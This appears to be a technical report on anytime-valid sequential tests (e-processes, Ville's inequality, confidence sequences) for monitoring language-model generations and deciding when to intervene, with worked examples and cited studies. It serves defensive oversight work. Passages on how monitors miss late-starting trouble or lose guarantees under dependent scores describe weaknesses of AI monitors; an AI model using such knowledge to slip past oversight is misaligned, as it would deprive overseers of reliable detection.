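# Anytime-valid sequential testing for deciding when to intervene during text generation

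## Why does checking a generation at every step raise the false-alarm rate?

Anytime-valid sequential testing is a family of statistical methods for evaluating evidence as it arrives. An ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the analyst fixes the amount of data in advance and checks the result once. An anytime-valid test keeps that rate however often the analyst checks and whatever their reason for stopping. Medical statisticians encountered the problem of repeated checking decades ago, when they began examining trial results before the trials were over. The same problem arises with large language models because a monitoring program can check the text after every word and intervene at any point.

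### The monitoring set-up

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. An overseer (a person, or more often another program) can therefore inspect the unfinished text at any step and intervene before the model generates the rest. The overseer might halt the generation, rewind it to an earlier point, resample some tokens, steer the model by altering its internal activations, or call in a human reviewer.

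Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe a general version of this setup in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. At each step t, the model emits a token, a reasoning step or a whole reply, and the monitor reads a number s_t that carries some information about whether the output is safe. For maths problems, they took s_t from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. For conversations, they used the probability of "safe" from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, given the conversation so far. Their simplest monitor raises an alarm the first time s_t drops below a threshold λ.

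Many existing guardrails check only once, at the end of the generation, which is easier than checking at every step. By then, the user may have read the harmful text, and the operator has paid for every token of it.

The null hypothesis is that the generation is fine, and raising an alarm means rejecting that hypothesis. "Fine" can mean that the generation will end safe, or that its scores stay at a healthy level throughout. If a model makes a mistake in the third line of a proof and corrects it in the fifth, the generation meets the first definition but not the second, because it ends safe but its scores dipped on the way.

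A monitor raises a false alarm if it flags a good generation at any point, and it misses a detection if a bad generation runs to its end without an alarm. Power is the share of bad generations that the monitor flags. Raising λ makes the monitor flag generations more readily, which increases both power and the false-alarm rate.

The moment of the alarm is a stopping time, meaning that the rule for when to act relies only on the past and present. "Halt at the first score below 0.2" is such a rule, but "halt at the lowest score of the generation" is not, because nobody can know which score is lowest until the text is finished. Choosing when to stop or act by looking at the data gathered so far is called optional stopping. A scientist can promise not to do this, but monitoring a generation requires it. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains that tests built for a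 fixed amount of data lose their error guarantees under optional stopping.

### What a needless intervention costs

False alarms matter because interrupting a good generation can do a great deal of harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* on agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They trained a small critic model to predict, partway through a task, whether the agent would fail. The critic did very well on the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.94, which means it rates a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one about 94% of the time.

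When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or let the action stand and added a warning. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, undoing and retrying lowered the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, scored 70.3% with or without this intervention.

The accounting behind this is short. Write f for the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, r for the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d for the share of would-be successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

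f·r − (1 − f)·d,

which is positive only when f is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of its tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore about 82%, so intervention should have helped a little, and on the full benchmark it did, by 2.8 percentage points. An agent that usually succeeds has much more to lose.

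Apart from random variation between runs of the same agent on the same task, a monitor can ruin a good run only by interrupting it. So d cannot exceed the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good runs that the monitor interrupts. A cap on false alarms is therefore useful even to an operator who doesn't know how well the agent copes with interruptions. Under a 5% cap, MiniMax-M2.1 could have lost at most 5% of its 64 points on HotPotQA, or about 3 points instead of 26. A high AUROC gives no such limit, because it measures how well the critic ranks cases, not how often it fires.

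### A fresh score at every token

Suppose the monitor compares a new score with a threshold after every token, as streaming token filters do. Suppose also that on a good generation each comparison has probability p of setting off a false alarm. One comparison stays silent with probability 1 − p. If the comparisons are independent, all n of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, and the probability of at least one false alarm is

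1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each token has an independent p = 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of no false alarm over 500 tokens is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. The monitor therefore interrupts about 39% of good generations at that length, and 86% at 2,000 tokens. A monitor that reacts to any low score interrupts whenever the lowest score in the generation falls below its threshold, and the lowest of 500 scores is usually far below a typical one.

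Independence is a strong assumption, and for language models it is mostly wrong. Llama Guard's score at the sixth turn of a conversation rests on the same text as its score at the fifth, plus one more turn, so the two will tend to move together. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the range that holds with no assumption about dependence:

p ≤ probability of any false alarm ≤ min(1, np).

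When each check has a false-alarm probability of p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-token generation can be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, so the per-token rate alone gives an operator almost no idea how many good generations will be flagged. The chance is 0.1% if all the checks err on the same generations, because the 499 later checks then add no new false alarms. It reaches 50% if no two checks ever err on the same generation, because their probabilities then add up. Scores that rise and fall together bring the rate below the 39% expected from independent checks, but only measurements on whole generations can show how far below.

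### A running test on accumulated data

Because single scores are noisy, the monitor could instead keep a running average of the token log-probabilities and test after every token whether that average has departed from its healthy level. Each test would then use all the data so far. The standard choice is the z-test, which divides the accumulated deviation by its standard error and, at the 5% level, rejects the null hypothesis when the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

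Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations for this kind of repeated testing in 1969. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that investigators had analysed the results of 33 while the trials were still running. Of the 38 trials with information on stopping rules, 22 had none. The right-hand column below gives Pocock's tabulated error rates for repeated z-tests at the 5% level, and the middle column applies the formula for independent checks at the same level.

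| Number of checks, each at 5% | Any false alarm, independent scores | Any false alarm, running z-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 53% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

Pooling greatly slows the growth of the false-alarm rate, because neighbouring looks share most of their data. Zhang's lecture notes, *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, give the correlation between the test statistic at look j and at a later look k as √(j/k) when the looks are equally spaced. The correlation between the ninth and tenth looks is 0.95, so the tenth adds few new false alarms. Between the first and the hundredth it is only 0.1. Once the data have grown a hundredfold, the statistic is nearly independent of its earlier value, and the test effectively has a new chance of a false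 alarm. The data can grow a hundredfold any number of times, which is why a false alarm is certain in the last row.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) attributes the higher false-alarm rate to letting the data determine when to stop. Let P_n be the p-value after n observations. For every n fixed in advance, the probability under the null that P_n ≤ α is at most α, so each look is valid on its own. But an analyst who stops at the first n with P_n ≤ α is reading the p-value at a data-dependent stopping time τ, and the bound does not carry over to P_τ. With most familiar tests, an analyst who waits long enough will always reject, even when the null is true, which the book calls "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Always Valid Inference* (2015), on website experiments, also gives 100% as the limit of the false-alarm rate.

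Repeated checking can raise the false-alarm rate far above its nominal level even in a finite run, and every generation is finite. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys in which respondents chose between hypothetical political candidates by coin flip, so no candidate attribute had any effect. A conventional 5% test, run after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, wrongly found an effect in about 35% of the surveys. An anytime-valid version of the test kept the rate below 5% on the same schedule. The conventional test's rate was slightly lower than Pocock's 37% for 100 looks, even though there were 241 looks, probably because the first look came late and the data then grew only 25-fold.

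These figures apply only roughly to text because they assume independent observations, and neighbouring tokens are far from independent. If high scores tend to follow high scores, a standard error that ignores this will be too small, and the true false-alarm rate will be higher than the table shows. The figures are also for two-sided tests, while a monitor usually needs to detect only falling scores. A one-sided test has somewhat different figures but the same limit.

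### Per token, per generation or per task

A false-alarm rate depends on the unit over which it is measured. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token can have a rate of 39% per 500-token generation. Gao argues that the burden of false alarms on the operator should be measured per task, whatever each row of the evaluation dataset represents. This seems right, because a false alarm that stops a coding job disrupts the user equally whichever token triggered it. Schirmer and colleagues likewise count a safe output as one false alarm if one or more of its scores fall below the threshold.

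In this report, the guarantees of anytime-valid monitoring apply to each generation separately, so a user task that takes several generations can have a higher false-alarm rate. If an agent needs ten generations to finish a task and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of good tasks will have at least one false alarm when the generations are independent, and up to 50% may when they are not. An operator who wants a guarantee for the whole task can treat all of its text as one long generation, or allow each of the ten generations a tenth of the task's total false-alarm rate.

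The false-alarm rate is the share of good generations that the monitor interrupts, which differs from the share of alarms that are false. If 1% of generations are bad, and the monitor catches 90% of those and interrupts 5% of the good ones, then out of 10,000 generations it flags 90 bad and 495 good. About 85% of its alarms are false, even though it has kept to its 5% limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how rare bad generations are and how much damage each one does, and the limit doesn't reflect either.

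### The requirement

An overseer who expects 500 tokens could bring the per-generation rate just under 5% by setting p at 0.01%. If the model then writes 2,000 tokens, the same threshold gives 18%, again supposing independence. Pocock proposed a similar repair for trials, with a stricter level at every look, and it too works only if the analyst decides the number of looks in advance. The length of a generation is rarely known until it ends. So the requirement has to cover every length at once:

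P(an alarm at any step t = 1, 2, 3, … | the generation is good) ≤ α.

Here α is the highest false-alarm probability the operator will accept for one generation, whether it is fifty tokens long or fifty thousand. A monitor that never raises an alarm trivially stays within this limit. The difficulty is staying within it while still catching bad generations, and Ville's inequality, a theorem about running measures of evidence, makes this possible.

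## How does an e-process keep the false-alarm rate fixed however often it is checked?

An e-process is a running measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis. It works like the money of a gambler who bets against the null as the data come in. If the null is true, the odds are fair at best, so a gambler who starts with 1 unit will rarely ever hold 100. A monitor that raises its alarm when the total reaches 100 will therefore rarely raise a false one, however often the overseer checks.

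Jean Ville proved the inequality behind this guarantee in 1939. It played a small part in statistics for decades, and *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) dates the surge of interest to around 2017. Glenn Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes replacing p-values with betting winnings in most statistical practice. On Shafer's rough scale, multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, and by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

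### The bet, chunk by chunk

Suppose a classifier reads a generation in chunks of 50 tokens and decides whether to flag each one. It flags a chunk with probability at most 0.05 if the generation is going well, whatever the earlier chunks contained, and with probability 0.30 if the generation has gone wrong. The null hypothesis is that the flag probability stays at or below 0.05 for every chunk.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each chunk multiplies that wealth by a factor:

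- a flag multiplies it by 0.30/0.05 = 6;
- no flag multiplies it by 0.70/0.95 = 0.737.

Each factor is a likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the observed result in a troubled generation divided by its probability in a healthy one. Healthy here means the edge of the null, where the flag rate is exactly 5%. At that edge the average factor is

0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 0.30 + 0.70 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the classifier flags only 2% of healthy chunks, the average factor is 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × 0.737 = 0.84, and the gambler tends to lose money. For a flag rate p the average is 0.737 + 5.263p, which is at most 1 for every p up to 0.05. No generation that satisfies the null offers the gambler a favourable bet.

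If the operator allows a false-alarm rate of α = 0.01, the monitor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α = 100. Three flags in a row are enough, because 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. A more mixed generation might go like this:

| Chunk | Flag? | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.737 | 0.74 |
| 2 | no | 0.737 | 0.54 |
| 3 | yes | 6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | yes | 6 | 19.5 |
| 5 | no | 0.737 | 14.4 |
| 6 | yes | 6 | 86 |
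| 7 | yes | 6 | 518, alarm |

In this example the wealth depends only on the number of flags and the number of chunks so far, so the procedure reduces to a schedule. The alarm sounds if the third flag comes by chunk 5, the fourth by chunk 12, the fifth by chunk 19, the sixth by chunk 26, and so on. A single flag never triggers it. A long healthy text will collect some flags by chance, and the number needed to trigger the alarm rises as the text grows.

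### E-values, test martingales and e-processes

Four terms describe objects of this kind, and writers do not always keep them apart.

An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The factor for a single chunk is an e-value, and so is the gambler's wealth after exactly ten chunks. The definition only covers a number computed at a fixed time, so the bound may not hold if you choose when to look based on the data.

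A test martingale is a nonnegative process that starts at 1. Under the null, its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The gambler's wealth is a test martingale if healthy chunks trigger flags at a rate of exactly 5%. If the expected next value can also be lower than the present one, the process is a test supermartingale. The wealth is a test supermartingale for the whole null, which includes every flag rate up to 5%.

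An e-process is a nonnegative process whose expected value under the null is at most 1 at every stopping time. Every test martingale is a test supermartingale, and every test supermartingale is an e-process.

A sequence of e-values need not be an e-process. Suppose each chunk gets a factor of 6 if it is flagged and 0.737 if it is not, and the factors are not multiplied together. Each chunk's factor has an expected value of at most 1. But an overseer who stops at the first flag always stops on a 6, so the expected value at that stopping time is 6. Multiplying the factors prevents this, because every unflagged chunk before the flag multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.737.

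An e-process need not be a supermartingale either. Suppose good text may be prose, with a flag rate of 5%, or code, with a flag rate of 20%, and the overseer doesn't know which. Text in trouble has a flag rate of 50%. The overseer can run one bet against each possibility and report the smaller wealth. After two unflagged chunks, the bet against prose has a wealth of 0.28 and the bet against code has 0.39, so the reported wealth is 0.28. If the text is code, the expected reported wealth after the next chunk is 0.31. This is an increase under the null, so the reported wealth is not a supermartingale. But it never exceeds the wealth of the bet against code, which has an expected value of 1 at every stopping time if the text is code, so the expected reported wealth is at most 1. The same argument applies if the text is prose, using the bet against prose.

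That is the general form of an e-process: for each way in which the null could be true, some test martingale lies on or above it. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the extra generality is useful for some very broad nulls, such as the hypothesis that the order of the data carries no information. For these nulls, a single gambler betting on the full data can never make money, but the minimum wealth across many simultaneous games can still grow when the null is false. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) defines e-processes more narrowly, as supermartingales, but the difference doesn't matter for the flagged chunks.

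### Ville's inequality

Write M_n for the wealth after n chunks. Ville's inequality is

P(M_n ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α under the null.

The proof takes a few lines. Let T be the first chunk at which the wealth reaches 1/α, and suppose the gambler stops betting at that point and keeps the money. After n chunks the gambler then holds M_min(T,n). Its expected value is at most 1, because each bet before T is fair or worse and nothing changes after T. Therefore

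1 ≥ E[M_min(T,n)] ≥ (1/α) · P(T ≤ n).

The second inequality leaves out the wealth of generations that have not reached the threshold, which is allowed because wealth is never negative. It also counts each generation that did reach the threshold as holding only 1/α, although it may hold more. Rearranging gives P(T ≤ n) ≤ α. This bound does not depend on n, so it holds for a text of any length, and letting n grow without limit gives the inequality. The same proof works for any e-process, since the earlier of T and chunk n is a stopping time.

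Wealth must never be negative, because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be sure of finishing ahead eventually. In an e-process, the gambler can't use this strategy because they can never stake more than the money in hand.

The inequality permits any stopping rule because it bounds the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α. An overseer might check after every chunk, after every tenth, or only when a user complains. The generation might end early because the budget ran out, or continue because the wealth reached 60 and someone wanted to see more. If an alarm requires a wealth of at least 100, a false alarm under any of these rules can occur only in a good generation whose wealth reaches 100, and at most 1% of good generations do. Checking more often therefore can't raise the false-alarm rate above 1%, whereas the repeated z-test has no such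 cap.

If the wealth reaches 120 at chunk 30 and falls to 50 by chunk 40, an overseer who checks at chunk 40 may still raise the alarm, because the bound covers the highest wealth so far. But the highest wealth so far is not itself an e-process, and the overseer can only continue betting with the 50 that remains.

The false-alarm guarantee also holds when earlier results determine which data to collect next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of likelihood ratio to audits of AI models. The auditor chooses each type of question after seeing how the model did on the earlier ones, and stops whenever the evidence seems sufficient. The null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum success rate on every sizeable group of inputs. If this is true, each bet is fair or worse for the auditor whichever group they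 pick, so the choice of questions can't raise the false-alarm rate. Some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Each observation was a test case rather than a chunk of unfinished text, but the same argument applies to text generation.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that every sequential test with a false-alarm rate of at most α, even one not based on betting, is equivalent to some e-process with a threshold of 1/α. That e-process equals 0 until the test rejects and 1/α from then on. At any stopping time, its expected value is 1/α times the probability that the test has rejected. Under the null hypothesis that probability is at most α, so the expected value is at most 1. A fixed threshold on each token is therefore also equivalent to an e-process, provided its false-alarm rate over the whole generation is at most α.

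An all-or-nothing process of this kind does not show how much evidence has built up before the alarm. In *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) address this by combining tests at many different levels into a single process, a suitably weighted sum of the tests' rejections. If the tests are asymptotically as fast as possible in a suitably strong sense, the combined wealth also grows at the fastest possible rate.

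### Which bet grows fastest

Validity requires only that each factor has a conditional average of at most 1 under the null. The choice of bet determines the test's power. For example, a gambler who never bets has a constant wealth of 1, which is a valid e-process but useless as a monitor because it never reaches the alarm threshold.

Every bet on whether a chunk will be flagged that is exactly fair at the null's boundary, a flag rate of 0.05, corresponds to an assumed flag rate q for generation that is in trouble. A flag multiplies the wealth by q/0.05, and a chunk with no flag multiplies it by (1 − q)/0.95. The table gives the average change per chunk in the natural logarithm of the wealth, in nats, for two true flag rates.

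| Assumed rate q | Flag | No flag | Growth if the true rate is 30% | Growth if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ×2 | ×0.947 | +0.170 | +0.021 |
| 30% | ×6 | ×0.737 | +0.324 | −0.096 |
| 60% | ×12 | ×0.421 | +0.140 | −0.530 |
| 80% | ×16 | ×0.211 | −0.259 | −1.125 |
| 100% | ×20 | ×0 | ruin | ruin |

In both columns, the best bet is the one whose assumed rate is the true rate. More generally, let P be the null distribution and Q the true one. Any fair bet can be written as a ratio R/P for some distribution R. Under Q, the expected logarithm of R/P equals the expected logarithm of Q/P minus the average of log(Q/R), which is never negative by Gibbs's inequality. The likelihood ratio Q/P is therefore the bet with the fastest expected logarithmic growth.

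Bets are compared by the expected logarithm of wealth because a bet with higher expected wealth can still lose everything. In a generation with a true flag rate of 30%, the bet in the last row multiplies the expected wealth by 6 per chunk, against 2.3 for the bet in the second row. But a single unflagged chunk reduces the gambler's wealth to zero, and later flags cannot restore it. That bet raises the alarm only if the first two chunks are both flagged, which happens in 9% of troubled generations. Ramdas and colleagues call this mistake "betting the farm". Wealth is a product of per-chunk factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and over many chunks the law of large numbers applies to that sum. John Kelly made this argument about repeated gambling in 1956, and Shafer applied it to statistical testing.

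The growth rate also gives a quick estimate of how long an alarm takes. The wealth has to grow from 1 to 100, which is ln 100 = 4.61 nats. At 0.324 nats per chunk, this takes about 14 chunks, or 700 tokens. Polson and colleagues prove that for likelihood ratios with well-behaved increments, the expected time to reach a threshold b is log b divided by the growth rate, plus a correction of smaller order. Here the correction adds about 2 chunks, making the exact average about 16, because a flag usually carries the wealth well past 100 and the excess also takes time to accumulate. The median is lower, as 52% of troubled generations have triggered the alarm by chunk 12.

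A stricter limit on false alarms adds fairly little delay, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Lowering α from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold tenfold, but this adds only 2.3 nats to its logarithm and about 7 chunks to the wait.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Analysts used the likelihood ratio as a running test long before the term "e-process" existed. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, updates the ratio after every observation. The analyst stops and rejects the null if the ratio rises to an upper threshold, or stops and accepts the null if it falls to a lower one.

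*Hypothesis testing with e-values* compares Wald's test with the best possible test of fixed sample size on a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. To keep both kinds of error at 5%, the fixed test needs 280 tosses. Wald's test, with thresholds of 20 and 0.05, needed an average of 138 tosses in simulations with the fair coin and 139 with the biased one. Checking the data after every toss therefore cut the average number of tosses by about half. Wald had proved that, for two fully specified hypotheses, no other test with error rates as low has a smaller expected sample size.

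A text monitor keeps the upper threshold and drops the lower one. If it accepted the null, it would stop checking, and a generation that has been healthy for thirty chunks can still go wrong in the thirty-first. The resulting test is close to the "power-one" tests that Darling and Robbins studied in the 1960s, which reject or continue but never accept. They are called "power-one" because they are certain to reject eventually under an alternative where the wealth keeps growing, though a text may end before that happens.

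Wald's test also fixes the stopping rule in advance. With an e-process, the operator can decide when to stop as the data come in, and the evidence is still valid.

### Scores between 0 and 1, and unknown alternatives

Most monitors produce a graded score and not a flag. Let a be a risk score between 0 and 1, and let the null be that its expected value, given the text so far, is at most μ0. A suitable factor is

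1 + λ(a − μ0), with λ between 0 and 1/μ0.

Each score a multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(a − μ0). Under the null, the conditional average of this factor is 1 + λ(E[a] − μ0), which is at most 1 whenever E[a] ≤ μ0. The upper limit on λ keeps the factor from going negative, even when a = 0. With μ0 = 0.2 and λ = 2, a score of 0.7 doubles the wealth and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8.

This factor requires only an upper bound on the mean score, not a model of how the scores are distributed. This is convenient for language models because nobody can write down the distribution of a classifier's scores. The flagged chunks are a special case where a is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, μ0 is 0.05 and λ is 5.263. The stake λ sets how aggressive the bet is. At λ = 1/μ0 = 20, the bet loses everything on the first unflagged chunk.

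The best λ depends on how often a bad generation draws flags, which the overseer seldom knows. The last column of the earlier table shows the effect of a wrong guess. If a bad generation draws flags on 10% of its chunks, twice the permitted rate, a bet tuned to a 30% flag rate loses about 0.1 nats of log-wealth per chunk on average. Although the null is false, the wealth tends to zero and the alarm will probably never sound. This bet breaks even at a flag rate of 14.6% and is effectively unable to detect problems that produce a lower rate.

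One remedy is for the gambler to put half a unit on the 10% bet and half on the 30% bet, and let both run. An average of e-processes is an e-process, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The total is always at least half of what either bet alone would have produced, so at worst the 30% bet has to reach 200 instead of 100. That takes an extra ln 2 = 0.69 nats, or about two chunks of delay. The monitor now gains wealth on mild trouble too, but at 0.021 nats per chunk it needs about 250 chunks to raise an alarm, because a weak signal needs a long text whatever the bet.

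Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, and it also works when the gambler spreads the initial stake over a continuous range of alternatives. The weights describe how the stake is divided. The false-alarm bound holds for any weights chosen before the data arrive, so they need not match anyone's beliefs, even though they have the same form as a Bayesian prior.

The other remedy is to learn the stake from the scores as they arrive. The gambler can use all earlier scores to choose λ for the next chunk, but must fix it before seeing that chunk's score. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes a version in which the gambler bets whatever stake would have grown the wealth fastest on the data so far, with a cap to prevent ruin. The gambler starts cautiously and needs some data to bet well, which is a disadvantage in short texts.

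### The price of the guarantee

Ville's inequality gives an upper limit, and the actual false-alarm rate is usually lower. Unused allowance means lost power, so it matters where the allowance goes. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, replaced the inequality with an exact account. For a test supermartingale with threshold b and a text of N chunks,

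1 = b · P(T ≤ N) + V + D + R,

where every term is an expected value under the null. V is the overshoot, the amount by which the wealth exceeds b when it crosses. D is the expected loss from bets that are worse than fair. R is the money left at the end in generations that never crossed. The proof follows the earlier proof of Ville's inequality, except that it keeps the quantities which that proof threw away.

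For a healthy text of 20 chunks with a flag rate of exactly 5% and a threshold of 100, the account is

1 = 0.42 + 0.32 + 0 + 0.26.

The false-alarm rate is therefore 0.42%, under the permitted 1%. About a third of that allowance is lost to overshoot, because wealth moves in sixfold jumps and rarely lands near 100. Another quarter goes unused because the text ends before the bet is settled. If the text never ended, R would shrink to zero and the false-alarm rate would rise to about 0.55%. When the healthy flag rate is below 5%, D also uses part of the allowance, which makes false alarms rarer.

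Ramdas and colleagues write that in practice overshoot is often a second-order effect. That is fair when each observation changes the wealth by a few per cent, but not when the signals are coarse, such as flags. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, recover some of the loss by modifying the test statistic so that it does not overshoot. When the null and the alternative are both fully specified, their version of the one-threshold test is uniformly better than the original.

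An operator who knows the maximum length of a text can also recover some of the loss by lowering the threshold. If no generation exceeds 20 chunks, a threshold of 46 keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.92%, still under the limit, and raises the share of troubled generations caught from 74% to 80%. de la Peña and colleagues report a similar gain when testing a fair coin against a 60% coin over 150 tosses at α = 5%. Lowering the threshold from 20 to about 13.2 raised the power from 64% to 71%. In both cases, the guarantee no longer holds beyond the maximum length. With the lower coin threshold, the false-alarm rate goes above 5% if the tosses continue past 150.

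### Missed generations and dependence on history

The guarantee covers only good generations, so it doesn't limit how many bad ones the monitor misses. In the example above, R was 0.26. Because the wealth is a likelihood ratio, R is also the probability that a troubled text of 20 chunks ends without an alarm. The monitor therefore misses about one in four such texts, even though the trouble begins with the first chunk and the gambler has guessed the flag rate exactly. A troubled text of only two chunks never triggers an alarm, because two flags raise the wealth only to 36, which is below the alarm threshold. Trouble that starts late is even harder to detect, because the healthy text before it will usually have reduced the wealth.

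The false-alarm guarantee depends on the null being right about good text at every step, given what came before. An average flag rate of 5% on healthy chunks is not enough. For example, good generations might sometimes discuss medicine, and the classifier might tend to flag medical passages several chunks in a row. If a chunk is flagged with probability 60% after a flagged chunk and 2.1% after an unflagged one, the overall flag rate is still 5%. But the probability that the first three chunks are all flagged is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8%, compared with about 0.01% if flags were independent. The false-alarm rate therefore exceeds the monitor's 1% limit by the third chunk, and it can only rise from there.

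The limit on false alarms failed because the bet used the wrong odds after a flag. A second flag still multiplied the gambler's wealth by 6, although it had a 60% chance in healthy text, so the average factor was 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.737 = 3.9. Ville's inequality requires each factor to average at most 1 in healthy text given the history, whether or not the chunks are independent. If the overseer knows about the runs, the bet after a flagged chunk can use 60% as the healthy rate. With a rate of, say, 80% in troubled text, a second flag in a row then multiplies the wealth by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 instead of 6. This restores the limit on false alarms, but the monitor needs more repeated flags before it can raise the alarm.

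## What do confidence sequences and alpha-spending offer instead?

The gambler's wealth measures the evidence against one null hypothesis, such as a flag rate of at most 5%, but it doesn't estimate the flag rate itself. A confidence sequence gives a range for that rate, and its error guarantee also holds however often the overseer checks. Alpha-spending, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate α among the checks, suits an overseer who can plan them.

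### Intervals that hold at every look

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with probability 95% at a sample size chosen beforehand. If an overseer recomputes it after every token, each interval is right with probability 95%, but the chance that all of them are right falls as the text grows. With no limit on length it falls to zero, for the same reason that the repeated z-test eventually rejects a true null. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, … for which

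P(C_t contains the true value at every t = 1, 2, 3, …) ≥ 1 − α.

Because "at every t" is inside the probability, the 95% applies to the whole series at once. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967 and prove that the guarantee holds for an interval picked in any way, even with hindsight. An overseer can read a finished text and report the interval that looked worst, and that interval still contains the true value with probability at least 95%.

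Researchers already use such intervals to evaluate language models. In *CELEUS*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues built them from e-processes to decide when a benchmark run has used enough questions. They reached their target precision with 54–62% fewer questions than the baselines.

### One bet for every candidate value

Any family of e-processes can be turned into a confidence sequence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, run a separate betting game for every candidate mean m between 0 and 1. Each game starts with 1 unit and is fair if the true mean is m. Writing W_t(m) for the wealth in game m, *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) gives the resulting set as

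C_t = {m : W_t(m) < 1/α}.

The overseer drops a candidate mean once the gambler's wealth in the game against it reaches 1/α, and the remaining candidates form the confidence set. The infinitely many games require no correction, because the set misses the true mean only if the gambler's wealth in the game against the true mean ever reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to α.

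In the flagged-chunk example, the gambler bet that the flag rate was 30% and not 5%. The same bet works against any candidate rate m below 30%. After k flags in n chunks, the wealth in that game is

(0.30/m)^k · (0.70/(1 − m))^(n − k).

In the seven-chunk text from that example, three of the first six chunks were flagged. With α = 1%, the games have excluded every rate below 4.7% by chunk 6. A fourth flag at chunk 7 raises this lower bound to 7.7%, which is above 5%. The wealth in the 5% game jumps from 86 to 518 at the same chunk, so both monitors raise the alarm there.

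The confidence sequence lets the overseer choose the tolerated level during generation, which a single e-process for the 5% null does not allow. If the overseer decides only at chunk 7 that the limit for this kind of text should be 7%, they can still raise the alarm, and the probability of a false alarm remains at most 1%.

### A boundary for scores between 0 and 1

Many monitors produce graded scores, and for these Howard and colleagues give a boundary in closed form. If X̄_t is the average of the first t scores, the interval is

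X̄_t ± (1/t) · √[(t/4 + ρ) · ln((t/4 + ρ)/(α²ρ))].

The t/4 appears because a score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The constant ρ, which the overseer fixes in advance, sets the text length at which the interval is most efficient. At α = 5%, a ρ of about 3 suits a text with 100 scores. Hoeffding's fixed-time interval, X̄_n ± √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), relies on the same assumption about the scores but is valid at only one sample size.

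| Scores so far | Fixed-time interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 0.43 | ± 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 100 | ± 0.136 | ± 0.152 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.043 | ± 0.051 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.0136 | ± 0.0178 | 1.31 |

The fixed-time interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, while the confidence sequence shrinks slightly more slowly, in proportion to √(ln t / t). The confidence sequence has to span a growing number of standard errors, because an interval that always spanned the same number would be certain to miss the true value eventually.

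Howard and colleagues also build a boundary that grows more slowly than √(ln t), at the slowest possible rate of √(ln ln t). They split the data into stretches that each multiply the sample size by a fixed factor, and give each stretch a smaller share of α than the last. In practice the √(ln t) boundary is often the better choice, because in their comparison it stayed narrower over about three orders of magnitude of sample size.

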